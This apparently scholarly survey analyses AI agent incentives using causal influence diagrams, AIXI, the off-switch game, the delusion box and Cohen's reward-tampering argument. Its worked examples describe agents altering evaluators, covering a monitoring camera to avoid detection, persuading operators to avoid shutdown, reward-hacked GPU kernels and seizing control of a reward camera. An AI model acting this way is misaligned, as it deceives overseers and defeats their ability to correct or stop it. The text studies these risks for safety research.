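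AlphaEvolve did this without needing an incentive to obtain computing power. Google's engineers chose efficiency as the criterion and decided which results to deploy. The rule for assigning jobs scored well because it wasted less capacity in a simulation of Google's data centres. It would have scored just as well if Google had planned to give all the recovered capacity to its email service. The extra capacity may help later searches, but that benefit comes after scoring, as it does when bubble sort frees memory.

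Later systems apply similar methods to the processors that AI runs on. NVIDIA's agents rewrote calculations from 124 AI models for the company's B200 processors. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes training a language model to write kernels, a kind of program that language models themselves depend on. It reports six kinds of exploit, including programs that called the standard routine they were meant to replace, then passed its answer through a kernel that only copied it. The same criterion can therefore lead to both programs that use hardware better and worthless programs that pass the test.

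### Which influences selection can find

A search can select an influence only if one of the candidates it tries already has that influence. Thompson's search tested about 250,000 circuits out of roughly 10^542 possible configurations. It also needed small improvements to build on. Earlier experiments failed when they scored only whether the output was above or below a threshold, and Layzell's failed when they rewarded only oscillation. Random mutation is therefore very unlikely to find an exploit that needs ten coordinated changes and gives no advantage until the tenth, whereas a language model trained on other people's code can propose all ten at once.

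The range of candidates also limits what selection can produce. No configuration of Thompson's chip could damage it, because all its internal connections ran in one direction. Selection therefore could not have produced a circuit that burned out the chip, even if a burnt-out chip had given an excellent reading.

If a candidate makes a lasting change to the machine, the benefit may go to a different candidate. Suppose the sorting network scores 63 nanoseconds and leaves the clock running at 70% speed after its test. Binary insertion is tested next and scores 56 nanoseconds, although it really takes 80, so the search returns binary insertion and discards the network that slowed the clock.

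The outcome is different if the search tests the same candidate repeatedly. NVIDIA's benchmark runs each program 10 times to warm up and then times 50 runs in each trial. A program that stores its answer on the first run can therefore score better by reusing it on all the later ones. In an evolutionary search, the program's descendants can also benefit. If a program saves its answer in a file and its descendants inherit the instructions for finding that file, they will score better than programs without those instructions, and the practice of saving answers can spread.

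Scoring by comparison removes some of these rewards. Li and colleagues time the reference program alongside each candidate and divide one time by the other, so a clock that runs at 70% speed for both leaves the speedup unchanged. Their training method then compares each program's reward r with those of other programs written for the same task, using

(r − mean) ÷ standard deviation.

This result stays the same if a change to the machine adds the same amount to every reward in the group or multiplies them all by the same positive number. A program gains only by improving its own reading more than the others'.

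Engineers can also try to stop changes from carrying over between tests. Thompson reset the chip before every test to remove traces of the previous circuit, and NVIDIA runs each submission in a separate process so that it can't affect later ones. These measures clear stored signals and data, but they don't cool a hot processor or repair a damaged clock.

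## How can one tell what an agent has an incentive to control?

An agent with a world model, unlike Thompson's search, can plan to influence its hardware, evaluator or operator. One way to predict which of these it could gain from influencing is to draw a causal influence diagram, which shows how the agent's choices and the rest of its environment affect its score.

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, illustrate the method with a program that recommends how many calories a user should eat. The diagram has a decision node for what the agent chooses (the calories) and a utility node for what it maximises (the user's fitness). Chance nodes represent everything else, here the user's physical activity and the step count on a fitness tracker. The arrows show direct causes:

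Activity → fitness ← calories; activity → step count → calories.

An arrow into a decision node means the agent observes that variable before choosing, so this program observes the step count but not the activity itself. The arrows never form a loop.

The diagram contains no numbers. A model adds them, such as how much fitness a certain diet produces at a certain level of activity. A policy is a rule that assigns a decision to each thing the agent might observe, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected utility. Researchers still use these diagrams; for example, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses them to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

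### Value of control

A variable has value of control if the best achievable score would rise were the agent able to set that variable. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues make this exact. Let V be the highest expected utility that any policy can achieve. Let V(X) be the highest that the agent could achieve if it also chose the rule that sets X, where the rule may depend only on the factors that already determine X. Then X has positive value of control when

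V(X) > V.

Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, gives the example of a player who earns one point for guessing how a fair coin has landed, without seeing it. The best policy earns 0.5 on average. If the player could also set the coin, they could place it heads up, guess heads and earn 1 every time, so the value of controlling the coin is the difference, 0.5.

One can often tell from the arrows alone that a variable has no value of control. The first step is to delete every arrow that brings the agent information it doesn't need. Information is unneeded if it doesn't help predict the utility the agent can affect, once the agent's decision and other observations are known. If no directed path (a route that follows the arrows forwards) then leads from the variable to a utility node, the variable has no value of control.

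Suppose the calorie program also receives an estimate of the user's walking distance, which the tracker calculates from the step count alone. The estimate can affect fitness only through the program's recommendation, and it adds no information because the program already has the step count. We can therefore delete the arrow from the estimate to the recommendation. This leaves no path from the estimate to fitness, so the program couldn't gain by controlling the estimate. It could gain by controlling the step count, because a more accurate count would lead to better recommendations. It could also gain by controlling the user's activity, which affects fitness directly.

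But the program cannot change how active the user is, since no arrow leads from the calories to the activity. The 2019 paper nevertheless called positive value of control an "intervention incentive". In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out that under this definition a chess program would always have an intervention incentive over its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way to bring that about.

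### Instrumental control incentives

An instrumental control incentive exists only over variables that the agent's decision can affect. To define it, let X_d be the value that X would take if the agent chose some alternative decision d. Let U(X_d) be the utility that would result if X took this value while everything else followed from the agent's actual decision. The agent has an instrumental control incentive over X if, under every optimal policy,

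E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o],

where E is the expected value and o is what the agent has observed. As Carey and colleagues spell out, the inequality needs to hold only for some d and for some o that can actually occur.

In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues imagine that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through a variable X, and the other affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy changes expected utility, the agent has an instrumental control incentive over X.

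The corresponding test on the diagram is whether a directed path runs from the decision, through X, to a utility node. The calorie program has no such path through the user's activity, but the recommender that Everitt and colleagues describe has one through the user's opinions, because the posts affect the opinions and the opinions affect the clicks. Designers could remove the path with a path-specific objective, such as scoring the recommender on the clicks it would get if opinions stayed the same.

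Finding no path rules out the incentive in every model with that diagram, whatever the model's numbers. Finding a path shows only that at least one model with that diagram contains the incentive, and researchers then say that the diagram admits it.

The proof that a path is enough for a diagram to admit an incentive constructs a model in which the incentive exists. The agent chooses 0 or 1, every variable along the path copies the one before it, and the utility is the last value copied. The optimal choice is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X behaved as though the agent had chosen 0, the utility would fall to 0, so the agent has an incentive to control X. Another model with the same arrows may not contain the incentive. Suppose the agent only has to choose among the four sorting procedures from earlier and can order a second processor. One processor can test all four almost instantly, so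 a second wouldn't improve the answer, and there is no incentive even though there is a path. According to Carey, nobody has yet established how often an incentive exists when the diagram admits one.

### Four diagrams for the sorting task

Extra hardware matters when the search is too long to finish in the time available. Suppose an agent has one hour to find a procedure that sorts a longer list of numbers. Exactly one of its many candidates needs few enough comparisons to pass. One processor would take 100 minutes to test them all, and the right candidate is equally likely to be anywhere in the testing order. The agent scores 1 for returning the right procedure and 0 otherwise.

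With one processor, the agent can test 60% of the candidates in an hour, so its chance of success is 0.6. With two processors for the whole hour, it could test them all and would certainly succeed. The second processor therefore has a value of control of 0.4. Whether the agent has an instrumental control incentive over it depends on what the agent can do.

In the first example, an agent returns a single answer, which a formula scores by counting comparisons. The agent chooses only a search plan, and a bad one might test the same candidates twice.

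Plan → procedure → score; processors → procedure; plan → heat.

There is a path from the processors to the score, but none from the plan to the processors, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive over them. The plan affects the machine's heat, but the heat is only a side effect because it has no path to the score.

This diagram treats the plan as the decision and the procedure as its result. If the procedure were the decision, the diagram would no longer show an incentive to control the processors, because an optimal policy would return the right procedure without needing more computing power. The definitions compare optimal policies, so limited computing power affects the result only if the diagram includes it. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt and colleagues treat computational limits as a separate influence on behaviour, alongside incentives.

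Now let the agent ask for a second processor before it searches. Asking takes time, during which it can't test anything.

Plan → processors → procedure → score; plan → time left → procedure.

The processors now lie on a path from the decision to the score. If asking takes 20 minutes, the agent has two processors for the remaining 40, which gives 80 minutes of processing and a 0.8 chance of success. This is higher than the 0.6 chance without asking, so the best plan is to ask. In general, if asking takes t minutes, the agent gets 2(60 − t) minutes of processing, which exceeds 60 only if t is less than 30.

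If asking takes 40 minutes, the chance of success falls to 0.4 and the best plan is not to ask. But the agent still has an instrumental control incentive over the processors, because the formal definition considers the decision's effect through the processors separately from its other effects. Through the processors alone, the decision could add a processor without using up any time, which would raise the chance of success from 0.6 to 1. An instrumental control incentive over a variable therefore means that the agent's influence through that variable matters to its score, even if the best action doesn't use that influence because doing so would lower the score too much in other ways.

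This agent makes two decisions, whether to ask for the second processor and how to search afterwards, and the value of asking depends on how it will search. If it were going to leave the processor idle, it would gain nothing by asking. Carey makes the same point with a lock that opens when 9 is entered twice. Once someone has entered 8, the next digit no longer matters. The diagram above avoids the problem by treating the whole plan as one decision.

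In another version, the agent can't obtain a processor but can edit the program that checks its answer. Its utility is now the recorded score.

Plan → procedure → recorded score; plan → evaluator → recorded score; processors → procedure.

The diagram admits an instrumental control incentive over the evaluator. If the agent could not edit the evaluator, the evaluator would still affect the recorded score, as it does on any real machine, but it would have only value of control.

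Finally, suppose the agent works on a new list every hour and its utility is the total score over many hours. An operator can stop it at any time, and the agent can send the operator messages.

Plan → operator → hours of running → later procedures → total score; processors → later procedures.

In this diagram, the agent can have an incentive to control the operator and the hours of running. If the agent's utility were only the score for the current list, and the operator could act only after that score was final, there would be no path from the operator to the utility, so the agent would have no incentive to control the operator.

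| What the agent can do | Value of control over processors | Incentive over processors | Incentive over evaluator | Incentive over operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return one answer, which a formula scores | Yes | No | No | No |
| Obtain a processor first | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Alter the evaluator | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Send messages to an operator who can stop it | Yes | No | No | Yes |

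More processors would help in all four cases, but only the agent that can place an order has an instrumental control incentive to acquire them. Omohundro's chess robot also has this incentive, because its actions can reach other computers.

### When does altering the evaluator pay?

Suppose the agent that can edit its evaluator has one hour, which it can spend either on honest work or on trying to alter the evaluator. Honest work passes with probability 0.6. The attempt to alter the evaluator succeeds with probability 0.8, and the evaluator then passes anything, even a blank page. If the attempt fails, the evaluator rejects the blank page. Trying to alter the evaluator therefore earns 0.8 on average and honest work earns 0.6, so the optimal policy is to try to alter it. With a second processor, honest work would be certain to pass and would become the optimal policy.

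Now suppose the engineers install a camera that catches the agent altering the evaluator with probability q, and that they subtract c points whenever this happens. Altering the evaluator is then worth

0.8 − qc.

This equals 0.6 when qc = 0.2. If the camera catches one attempt in four, the agent prefers honest work once the penalty exceeds 0.8 points. On a harder task, where honest work passes with probability 0.3, qc has to exceed 0.5.

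| Chance that the camera catches the agent | Penalty at which it is indifferent (honest work passes 60% of the time) | Penalty at which it is indifferent (honest work passes 30% of the time) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 1 |
| 25% | 0.8 | 2 |
| 5% | 4 | 10 |

A penalty that works on easy tasks can therefore fail on hard ones. The engineers can also cancel the agent's pass when they catch it. If the camera is as likely to catch successful attempts as failed ones, altering the evaluator is worth 0.8(1 − q) − qc. When the chance of catching the agent, q, is 25%, this equals 0.6 even without a penalty (c = 0).

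A large enough penalty for altering the evaluator outweighs the benefit and changes the agent's best action, but the agent still has an instrumental control incentive over the evaluator. If one copy of its decision altered only the evaluator while the other worked honestly in front of the camera, the agent would pass with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92, compared with 0.6 for honest work alone.

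The penalty also adds a path to the diagram, from the plan through the camera to the score. If the camera catches 25% of attempts and the penalty is 1 point, altering the evaluator is worth 0.55 and the agent works honestly. But if the agent could also cover part of the lens without losing points, reducing the chance of being caught to 10%, altering the evaluator would be worth 0.7. The engineers would then have to protect the camera as well as the evaluator.

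### An operator who can stop the agent

An agent can avoid being stopped in two ways. Carey describes a chatbot scored on how long a person talks to it. It can steer the conversation so that the person never asks it to shut down, or it can ignore the request and open a new chat window. Carey also distinguishes deciding to obey from actually shutting down, because an agent that has already created other programs to continue its work may be unable to stop them.

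Whether either is worth doing depends on how much the agent could still score. Suppose the agent that works on a new list every hour expects the operator to stop it tonight. Writing a persuasive message would take an hour, which costs it 0.6 points on average. If the message has probability p of winning n more hours, it gains 0.6np points on average. The message is therefore worth writing when

p > 1/n.

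A message with more than a 10% chance of working is worth writing when ten more hours are at stake, but no message is worth writing when only one is. An agent that counts its score over a longer period therefore has more to gain from influencing its operator, even if the task stays the same.

An agent can also have an incentive to cooperate with its operator. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can act, switch itself off, or wait while a person decides whether to let it act. The robot's utility is the person's utility, but the robot is unsure whether the action would be good for them. Suppose the action is worth 1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A rational person who knows the action's value will allow it only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 on average, and the robot does best by leaving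 the person in control of the switch.

If A is the value of the action, the robot's gain from waiting for such a person is

E[max(A, 0)] − max(E[A], 0),

which is never negative. It shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If the action is good with probability 0.9, acting is worth 0.8 and waiting 0.9, so the gain is only 0.1. A robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting.

The result is weaker when people make mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to arbitrary beliefs and kinds of human irrationality, and shows that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. In the example above, if the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 0.6 − e, so the robot does better by acting without permission once e exceeds 0.4. For the more confident robot, the threshold is 0.1.

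A rational person can also choose badly for lack of information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that an AI system can have an incentive to disable its off switch when it and the person each see only part of the situation. If the person sees everything the system sees, the system can always defer to them.

None of this gives the sorting agent a reason to defer. The robot benefits from waiting because the person's choice depends on the value the robot is trying to maximise. The sorting agent's score depends on comparisons, and an operator who stops it to save electricity isn't correcting a mistake about them. The argument for deferring relies on the agent being uncertain about what it maximises, and an exact criterion can remove that uncertainty.

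### Missing arrows and imperfect agents

A diagram can rule out an incentive only if it includes every relevant arrow. In an example adapted from Carey, an agent sets a switch to 0 or 1, a lamp copies it, and the score is the sum of the two. Someone who sees that the score is always twice the switch setting might draw an arrow from the switch to the score and leave out the one from the lamp to the score. Their diagram would predict the right score for every choice the agent can make, but it would wrongly rule out an incentive over the lamp. Watching the agent can't reveal this mistake, but unscrewing the bulb would. Similarly, the engineers who timed their chips on a test bench would probably have left out the arrow from the layout to the clock.

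Everitt and colleagues reply in *Agent Incentives* that designers often know the arrows because they chose the agent and its objective. This is reasonable for a recommender scored by its number of clicks. It is less convincing for an agent that can run any program on a networked computer, since its designers would have to foresee everything those programs could affect. The arrows may also change over time, which is hard to represent in these diagrams.

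The result can also depend on which part of a system we treat as the agent. Q-learning is a form of reinforcement learning in which a program estimates the total reward from each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. If we treat the whole program as an agent that maximises reward, the future state of its environment lies on a path to its utility, so the diagram admits an incentive over that state. If we treat only the part that picks the highest estimate as the agent, its utility is the estimate and the future state becomes a side effect. Carey credits this example to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and notes that the program is physically the same in both cases, so any harmful influence on the future may be just as finely tuned to its objective.

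An agent may also behave as if it had an incentive that it lacks. Carey and colleagues warn that ruling out an incentive over one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it. Suppose an agent loses points for error messages, and its operator stops it after reading too many. The agent gains by suppressing the messages, so it tends to avoid being stopped, even if being stopped has no effect on its score.

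All of these definitions also concern optimal policies, which a trained neural network may not follow. The network might never discover how to edit the evaluator, or it might not plan about the world at all. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies what common reinforcement learning algorithms eventually learn when a supervisor sometimes overrides their actions. Some algorithms ignore the overrides completely, while others learn to avoid those that reduce their reward. Developers can therefore affect whether an agent resists interruption by choosing its training algorithm, even if the task and reward stay the same.

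Experiments can show whether a particular agent responds to an incentive. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) describes a benchmark for language-model agents that includes two versions of a task. The agent has permission to take a certain action in both versions, but the action helps with the task in only one. If an agent takes the action more often when it helps, the difference can't be due to permission.

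## What does a boundary between agent and environment leave out?

Causal diagrams like those for the sorting agent show what a decision affects, but they leave out anything that could change how the agent decides. In these diagrams, only information can reach the decision. They assume a Cartesian boundary, meaning that the agent is separate from its environment and exchanges only actions and observations with it. The name refers to René Descartes, who held that mind and body are different substances.

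The standard example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal reinforcement-learning agent. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare it to a person playing a video game, who only watches the screen and presses buttons. The player may lose, but nothing in the game can change how the player chooses.

The boundary leaves the computer that would run AIXI outside AIXI's model, so AIXI may fail to foresee what happens if that computer breaks. But the evaluator is part of the environment that AIXI models, so AIXI can have an incentive to alter it.

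### How AIXI chooses an action

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the formula for AIXI's action at step k of a run that ends at step m:

a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} (r_k + … + r_m) × w(h),

where w(h) is the sum of 2^(−ℓ(q)) over all programs q that reproduce the history h on a computer U.

Here a is an action, o an observation and r a reward, and h lists all three for every step from the first to step m. The formula is easiest to read from the right, starting with the weight w(h). Each q is a computer program that stands for one possible environment, and U is a universal computer, which can run any program. When U runs q on the agent's actions, it outputs the observations and rewards that environment would return. A program counts towards w(h) if its output matches those in h. The length of q in bits is ℓ(q). Each extra bit halves a program's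 weight, so simple environments count for more.

The brackets contain the total reward from now until the end. The terms to their left cover the future step by step. Each Σ sums over the environment's possible responses, and each "max" selects AIXI's best action at that step. The "arg max" at the front gives the action with the highest result.

Suppose only two programs existed. A 3-bit program predicts a reward of 1 for pressing the left button and 0 for the right, and a 5-bit program predicts the reverse. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so for the next reward alone, pressing left is worth 1/8 and pressing right is worth 1/32. AIXI therefore presses left. If the reward is 0, the 3-bit program no longer matches the history, and AIXI presses right from then on.

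The real AIXI formula covers infinitely many programs, and no computer can calculate it exactly, so its value is theoretical. According to Demski and Garrabrant, researchers can show under some assumptions that AIXI does reasonably well in every environment that a program can describe.

### The checker's file and the anvil

AIXI receives both observations and rewards from its environment. Suppose it has to find sorting procedures, and a checker on a university server sends it a 1 for each good one. Some of the programs q that AIXI uses to model its environment describe the server, the checker's file and the cable. If one of these programs has matched all the observations and rewards so far, and it predicts that editing the file will produce a 1 every hour, the formula credits the edit with all of those rewards. The formula includes the reward r but not the checker's rule about comparisons.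 AIXI can therefore have an instrumental control incentive over its evaluator.

Every program q takes AIXI's actions as an input, and the formula assumes that AIXI will keep choosing the best action until step m, whatever happens in between. A program can describe the server room in detail, including a processor that looks exactly like AIXI's own, but it cannot represent the fact that crushing this processor would change the result of the "max".

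This is the anvil problem. Alignment Forum's *Anvil Problem* quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that AIXI will eventually drop an anvil on its own head "just to see what happens". That prediction is stronger than the formula supports, because being unable to represent why the anvil is dangerous doesn't give AIXI a reason to drop it. Some of AIXI's programs predict rewards of 0 after the anvil lands. Others stop printing then, which *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI*, a post by Wyeth on the forum LessWrong, treats as a form of death. If such programs carry enough weight, AIXI won't drop the anvil.

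It's unclear where this weight would come from, since AIXI can't learn from a fatal accident of its own. Hutter has suggested that a person watch AIXI and lower its reward as soon as it starts to lift the anvil. *The Problem with AIXI* objects that this wouldn't correct AIXI's beliefs. AIXI would remain certain that damage to its body could never corrupt its memories, even if it could predict the reading of a sensor pointed at the memory cells. It might therefore learn to avoid anvils but not other hazards, such as floods.

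An operator who unplugs the machine affects both sides of the boundary. AIXI's programs can describe a person pulling the plug and the rewards then stopping, so AIXI can plan to keep that person away from the plug. It would do this for the same reason it would edit the checker's file, since both actions affect r. But it couldn't represent the fact that without power it would stop choosing actions.

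Wyeth accepts that AIXI is a dualist but expects a small change to be enough. He notes that humans survived for thousands of years while believing their minds were separate from their bodies, and that evolution seems to have protected them with pain. He proposes having the agent compare the actions its body took with those the formula would have chosen. If engineers interfere harmlessly with the processor, the two sometimes differ, and the agent learns that physical events can corrupt its actions. It could then infer that an anvil dropped on the processor would corrupt them permanently.

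This repair would also give the agent an incentive to control its hardware. An agent that avoids anvils because they corrupt its actions has the same reason to avoid a technician who comes to replace its processor. It might even count its early mistakes, made on a slow computer, as corrupted actions and look for a faster computer, though nobody has proved that it would.

### Agents that are part of their environment

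Demski and Garrabrant explain the boundary with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and can hold every possible game in his head. He never has to think about himself, so he can treat himself as indivisible and unchanging. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She is smaller than that world, so she can't store an exact model of it. She is made of the same material as everything else in it, so her surroundings can change her and she can change herself.

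Emmy is an embedded agent, and so is every real computer program. Demski and Garrabrant add that an embedded agent has no well-defined channels for input and output. A program on a server can send a message through its official output, but it can also affect the room through its heat or memory use. If someone copies the program to another server, it isn't clear which machine's behaviour counts as its action.

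Kosoy and Appel argue in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* that the laws of physics don't single out any agent, so a physical theory predicts an agent's observations only once someone adds "bridge rules", which specify where the agent is and how, for example, a pattern of light becomes the pixels of its camera image. They add that some events are simple to describe in terms of the agent's observations but complicated to describe in terms of physics. If a towel lands on the camera, every pixel goes black. An AIXI-like agent can easily form the hypothesis that the world works differently after an all-black image, although a towel doesn't alter the laws of physics.

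If the boundary is removed and the agent models itself, it can have trouble evaluating actions it knows it won't take. Suppose an agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note and knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the $10. To evaluate the alternative, it might calculate its expected gain given that it takes the $5, but that event has probability zero, so the calculation divides zero by zero. Demski and Garrabrant also describe an agent that searches for proofs about its own actions and ends up taking the $5, because it has proved that if it takes the $10 it will get nothing. The proof is valid, and its conclusion is true because the agent never takes the $10 and, in logic, an "if" statement with a false condition is true.

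A second difficulty is that AIXI's hypotheses don't include any world that contains AIXI. They cover only environments that a program can at least approximate from below, and no program can approximate AIXI that way. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out, if two AIXI agents interact, each has an environment that contains an AIXI, so neither has the true environment among its hypotheses. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute avoided this problem by giving agents and environments access to the same hypothetical device, a "reflective oracle". Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this version, but it still requires unlimited computation.

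### What Wyeth and Hutter prove

Wyeth and Hutter set out to turn the informal complaints about AIXI into theorems. They mostly study joint AIXI, a variant that predicts its own actions and the environment's responses as a single sequence. Joint AIXI can therefore treat its actions as events that might follow from the rules of the world, which makes it the most direct attempt to put AIXI inside its environment.

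Wyeth and Hutter prove a negative result for a very simple environment, in which the reward at each step equals the agent's last action, 0 or 1. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never fully learns this pattern, and the total probability it assigns to the correct rewards falls towards zero. The original AIXI can't fail in this way because one of its programs is "the reward copies the action". That program has a fixed weight, and the total probability of the correct rewards never falls below that weight.

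The difference arises because joint AIXI treats the agent's actions as evidence. Suppose it gives two programs equal weight, and the first assigns the agent's next action a probability of 0.9 while the second assigns it 0.1. Once the agent takes that action, the first program has nine times the weight of the second, before any reward has arrived. A program can therefore gain influence by predicting the agent's actions well, even if it predicts rewards badly.

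A small correction removes much of the problem. Joint AIXI's probabilities can add up to less than one, because some programs stop printing, so the correction divides each probability by their total. Probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5 for the two responses become 0.375 and 0.625. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, with this correction, the predictions become right in the long run in every deterministic environment, whatever the agent does. They don't know whether this extends to environments that involve chance.

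These theorems show that a variant of AIXI can fail to predict its environment, not that AIXI would damage its own hardware. The sequence of actions that defeats joint AIXI is one an adversary would pick, and Wyeth and Hutter say they don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce it. The case for the anvil problem still rests on what the original formula can represent. That is a good reason to distrust AIXI near its own processor, but it isn't enough to predict what AIXI would do there.

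### The delusion box

AIXI's other problem, its incentive to alter the evaluator, raises the question of whether the agent's goal is the value that the criterion defines or the reading that stands for it. Arbital's *Environmental goals* gives the example of an agent that people reward for putting an apricot on a plate. They intend that only a real apricot will produce the rewarded sensor reading, but a capable agent could produce it in other ways, such as by holding a photograph of an apricot in front of the camera.

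Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, analyse this situation with an imaginary device called the delusion box, which sits between the agent and the world. At every step the agent sends out an ordinary action and a short program. The box applies that program to whatever the world sends back and passes the result to the agent. At first the box leaves what the world sends back unchanged.

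Ring and Orseau consider four agents modelled on AIXI. The first maximises reward, so it programs the box to turn every reward into a 1. To see when it starts, let P be the probability it gives to the box's existence and r̄ the average reward it would earn honestly. Using the box is worth more than P per step. Leaving it alone is worth less than Pr̄ + (1 − P), even on the generous assumption that honest work would earn the full 1 if there were no box. The agent therefore starts using the box, at the latest, when

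P > 1/(2 − r̄).

The threshold is 2/3 if honest work earns 0.5 on average, and about 0.91 if it earns 0.9. An agent that is bad at its task therefore needs less evidence before it switches to the box, much as the agent that could edit its evaluator had more to gain by doing so on hard tasks.

The second agent is scored on whether its observations satisfy some goal, and each step of delay halves the value of success. Suppose it would need ten actions to reach the goal without the box, but only three faked observations with it. It will use the box if P exceeds 2^(3−10), or 1/128. The third agent is scored on how well it predicts its observations, so it has the box send easily predicted ones.

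Only the fourth agent mostly leaves the box alone. It wants to learn as much as possible about its environment, and a stream it wrote itself would teach it nothing about the world behind the box. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general AI. But *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) objects that this agent has a very specialised goal, and that people need a way to prevent self-delusion in agents with other jobs. It also notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments look formal but aren't complete proofs. Ring and Orseau themselves call most of their results "statements" supported by "arguments".

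The second agent fails because its goal is defined over observations. Omohundro's remedy for the problem with the chess robot's register is to give the robot a goal about the world itself. A goal of that kind would also remove the second agent's reason to use the box.

Ring and Orseau then move the agent's code into the environment, where other things can read and rewrite it. In a simplified case, the environment can replace the code only with a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output 0. The original code keeps the reward at 1 for ever, so the reward is 1 exactly when the code is intact. An optimal reward-maximiser that already knows its environment behaves just like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its code.

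An agent that was indifferent to its hardware thus begins to protect itself once the model includes its code. Ring and Orseau still assume that an infinitely fast computer outside the world runs the code. Their agent would defend its code against editing, but it couldn't foresee a threat to the outside computer.

### A box that shows a number and a camera that reads it

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) makes a more ambitious argument. It argues that a sufficiently advanced agent that learns how its environment works and plans over the long term would probably interfere with the source of its reward, with fatal results for humanity. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* summarises the paper's main example. A magic box displays how good the world is as a number between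 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to a reinforcement-learning agent as its reward.

The agent has to work out what its reward depends on. All its experience is equally consistent with the reward being the number on the box or the number the camera records. To test this, the agent can put a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward will match the paper, so from then on the agent tries to control what the camera records. It can always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people.

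Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* lists the six assumptions that the argument needs.

| Assumption | Its part in the argument |
|---|---|
| 1. An advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do | It thinks of both the box and the camera |
| 2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | It runs a test if the test is worth the cost |
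| 3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the intended hypothesis | It takes the camera hypothesis seriously |
| 4. A test costs little | It finds out that the camera determines the reward |
| 5. If no theoretical argument rules something out, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it | It can gain lasting control over the camera |
| 6. An advanced agent can beat a weaker one at a game that it is possible to win | People can't stop it |

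Some researchers object to the first assumption because they doubt that reinforcement learning produces agents that try to get reward. Cohen describes discussing with some of them an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. Cohen argues that the agent can't do well unless it uses its first attempts at each game to work out where the reward comes from. The objectors replied that people manage by starting with ideas of what counts as success in a game and adjusting them. Cohen considers this equivalent, since reward is the measure of success in these games.

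Cohen is right that some tasks require an agent to reason about the source of its reward. But an agent can predict that covering the camera would raise its reward and still not try to cover it, if training has given it some other goal. The first assumption concerns the agent's ability to form hypotheses. The argument also depends on the agent choosing actions for the reward they bring. AIXI does so by definition, but researchers would have to find out whether a trained neural network does.

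The third assumption fails for some optimisers, as Cohen accepts. In Hear This Idea's interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, he uses chess as an example. "I get reward when I win at chess" is a far simpler hypothesis than one that includes the Earth, a computer on it and a chess game that the computer simulates. A program that has seen only chessboards would assume the simple hypothesis and never test it. AIXI would give the longer hypothesis a weight smaller by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30, if it needed 100 extra bits, but by a factor of only 8 if it needed three.

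The number of extra bits depends on what else the agent has to know. An agent that repairs servers needs a model of computers, cables and cameras anyway, so the camera hypothesis adds few bits. The bridge rules that Kosoy and Appel describe also support this, because an agent that predicts its own camera images already needs some account of how the camera works. A theorem prover that sees only formulas is closer to the chess program, while an agent that maintains the server the prover runs on is closer to Cohen's example.

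One of the interviewers asks whether the developers could settle the matter by holding up false numbers during training and telling the agent to ignore them. Cohen replies that they would have to tell it through some physical signal, such as a button. The agent could then hypothesise that its reward is what the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the button. This hypothesis is longer than the old one, and Cohen would like to see research on whether such tricks could make it too complicated for the agent to consider.

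The second and fourth assumptions depend on what a test would cost. Suppose honest work keeps the box at 0.9 on average, and control of the camera would raise the reward to 1. The agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of p and has n rewards still to come. A test that costs c is then worth running if

0.1pn > c.

With p = 0.2 and c = 1, a test is worthwhile only if more than 50 rewards remain. In Cohen's example, the box hypothesis is a billion times more likely and only five more rewards count, so a test would be pointless.

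The risk of being caught changes this calculation. Suppose the operators switch the agent off with probability s if they see the paper, ending its rewards. Even ignoring c, testing is worth (1 − s)(0.9 + 0.1p)n, compared with 0.9n for honest work. With p = 0.2, the agent should test only if s is below about 2%. A longer future doesn't raise this threshold, because n multiplies both sides. The fourth assumption therefore in effect requires that the agent can find a test that almost nobody would notice. Cohen thinks a brilliant agent usually could, and that anyone who claims that every test would sacrifice a lot of reward has to rule out a vast number of possibilities. The agent may even learn the answer without acting, for example if a fly lands on the lens and the reward changes.

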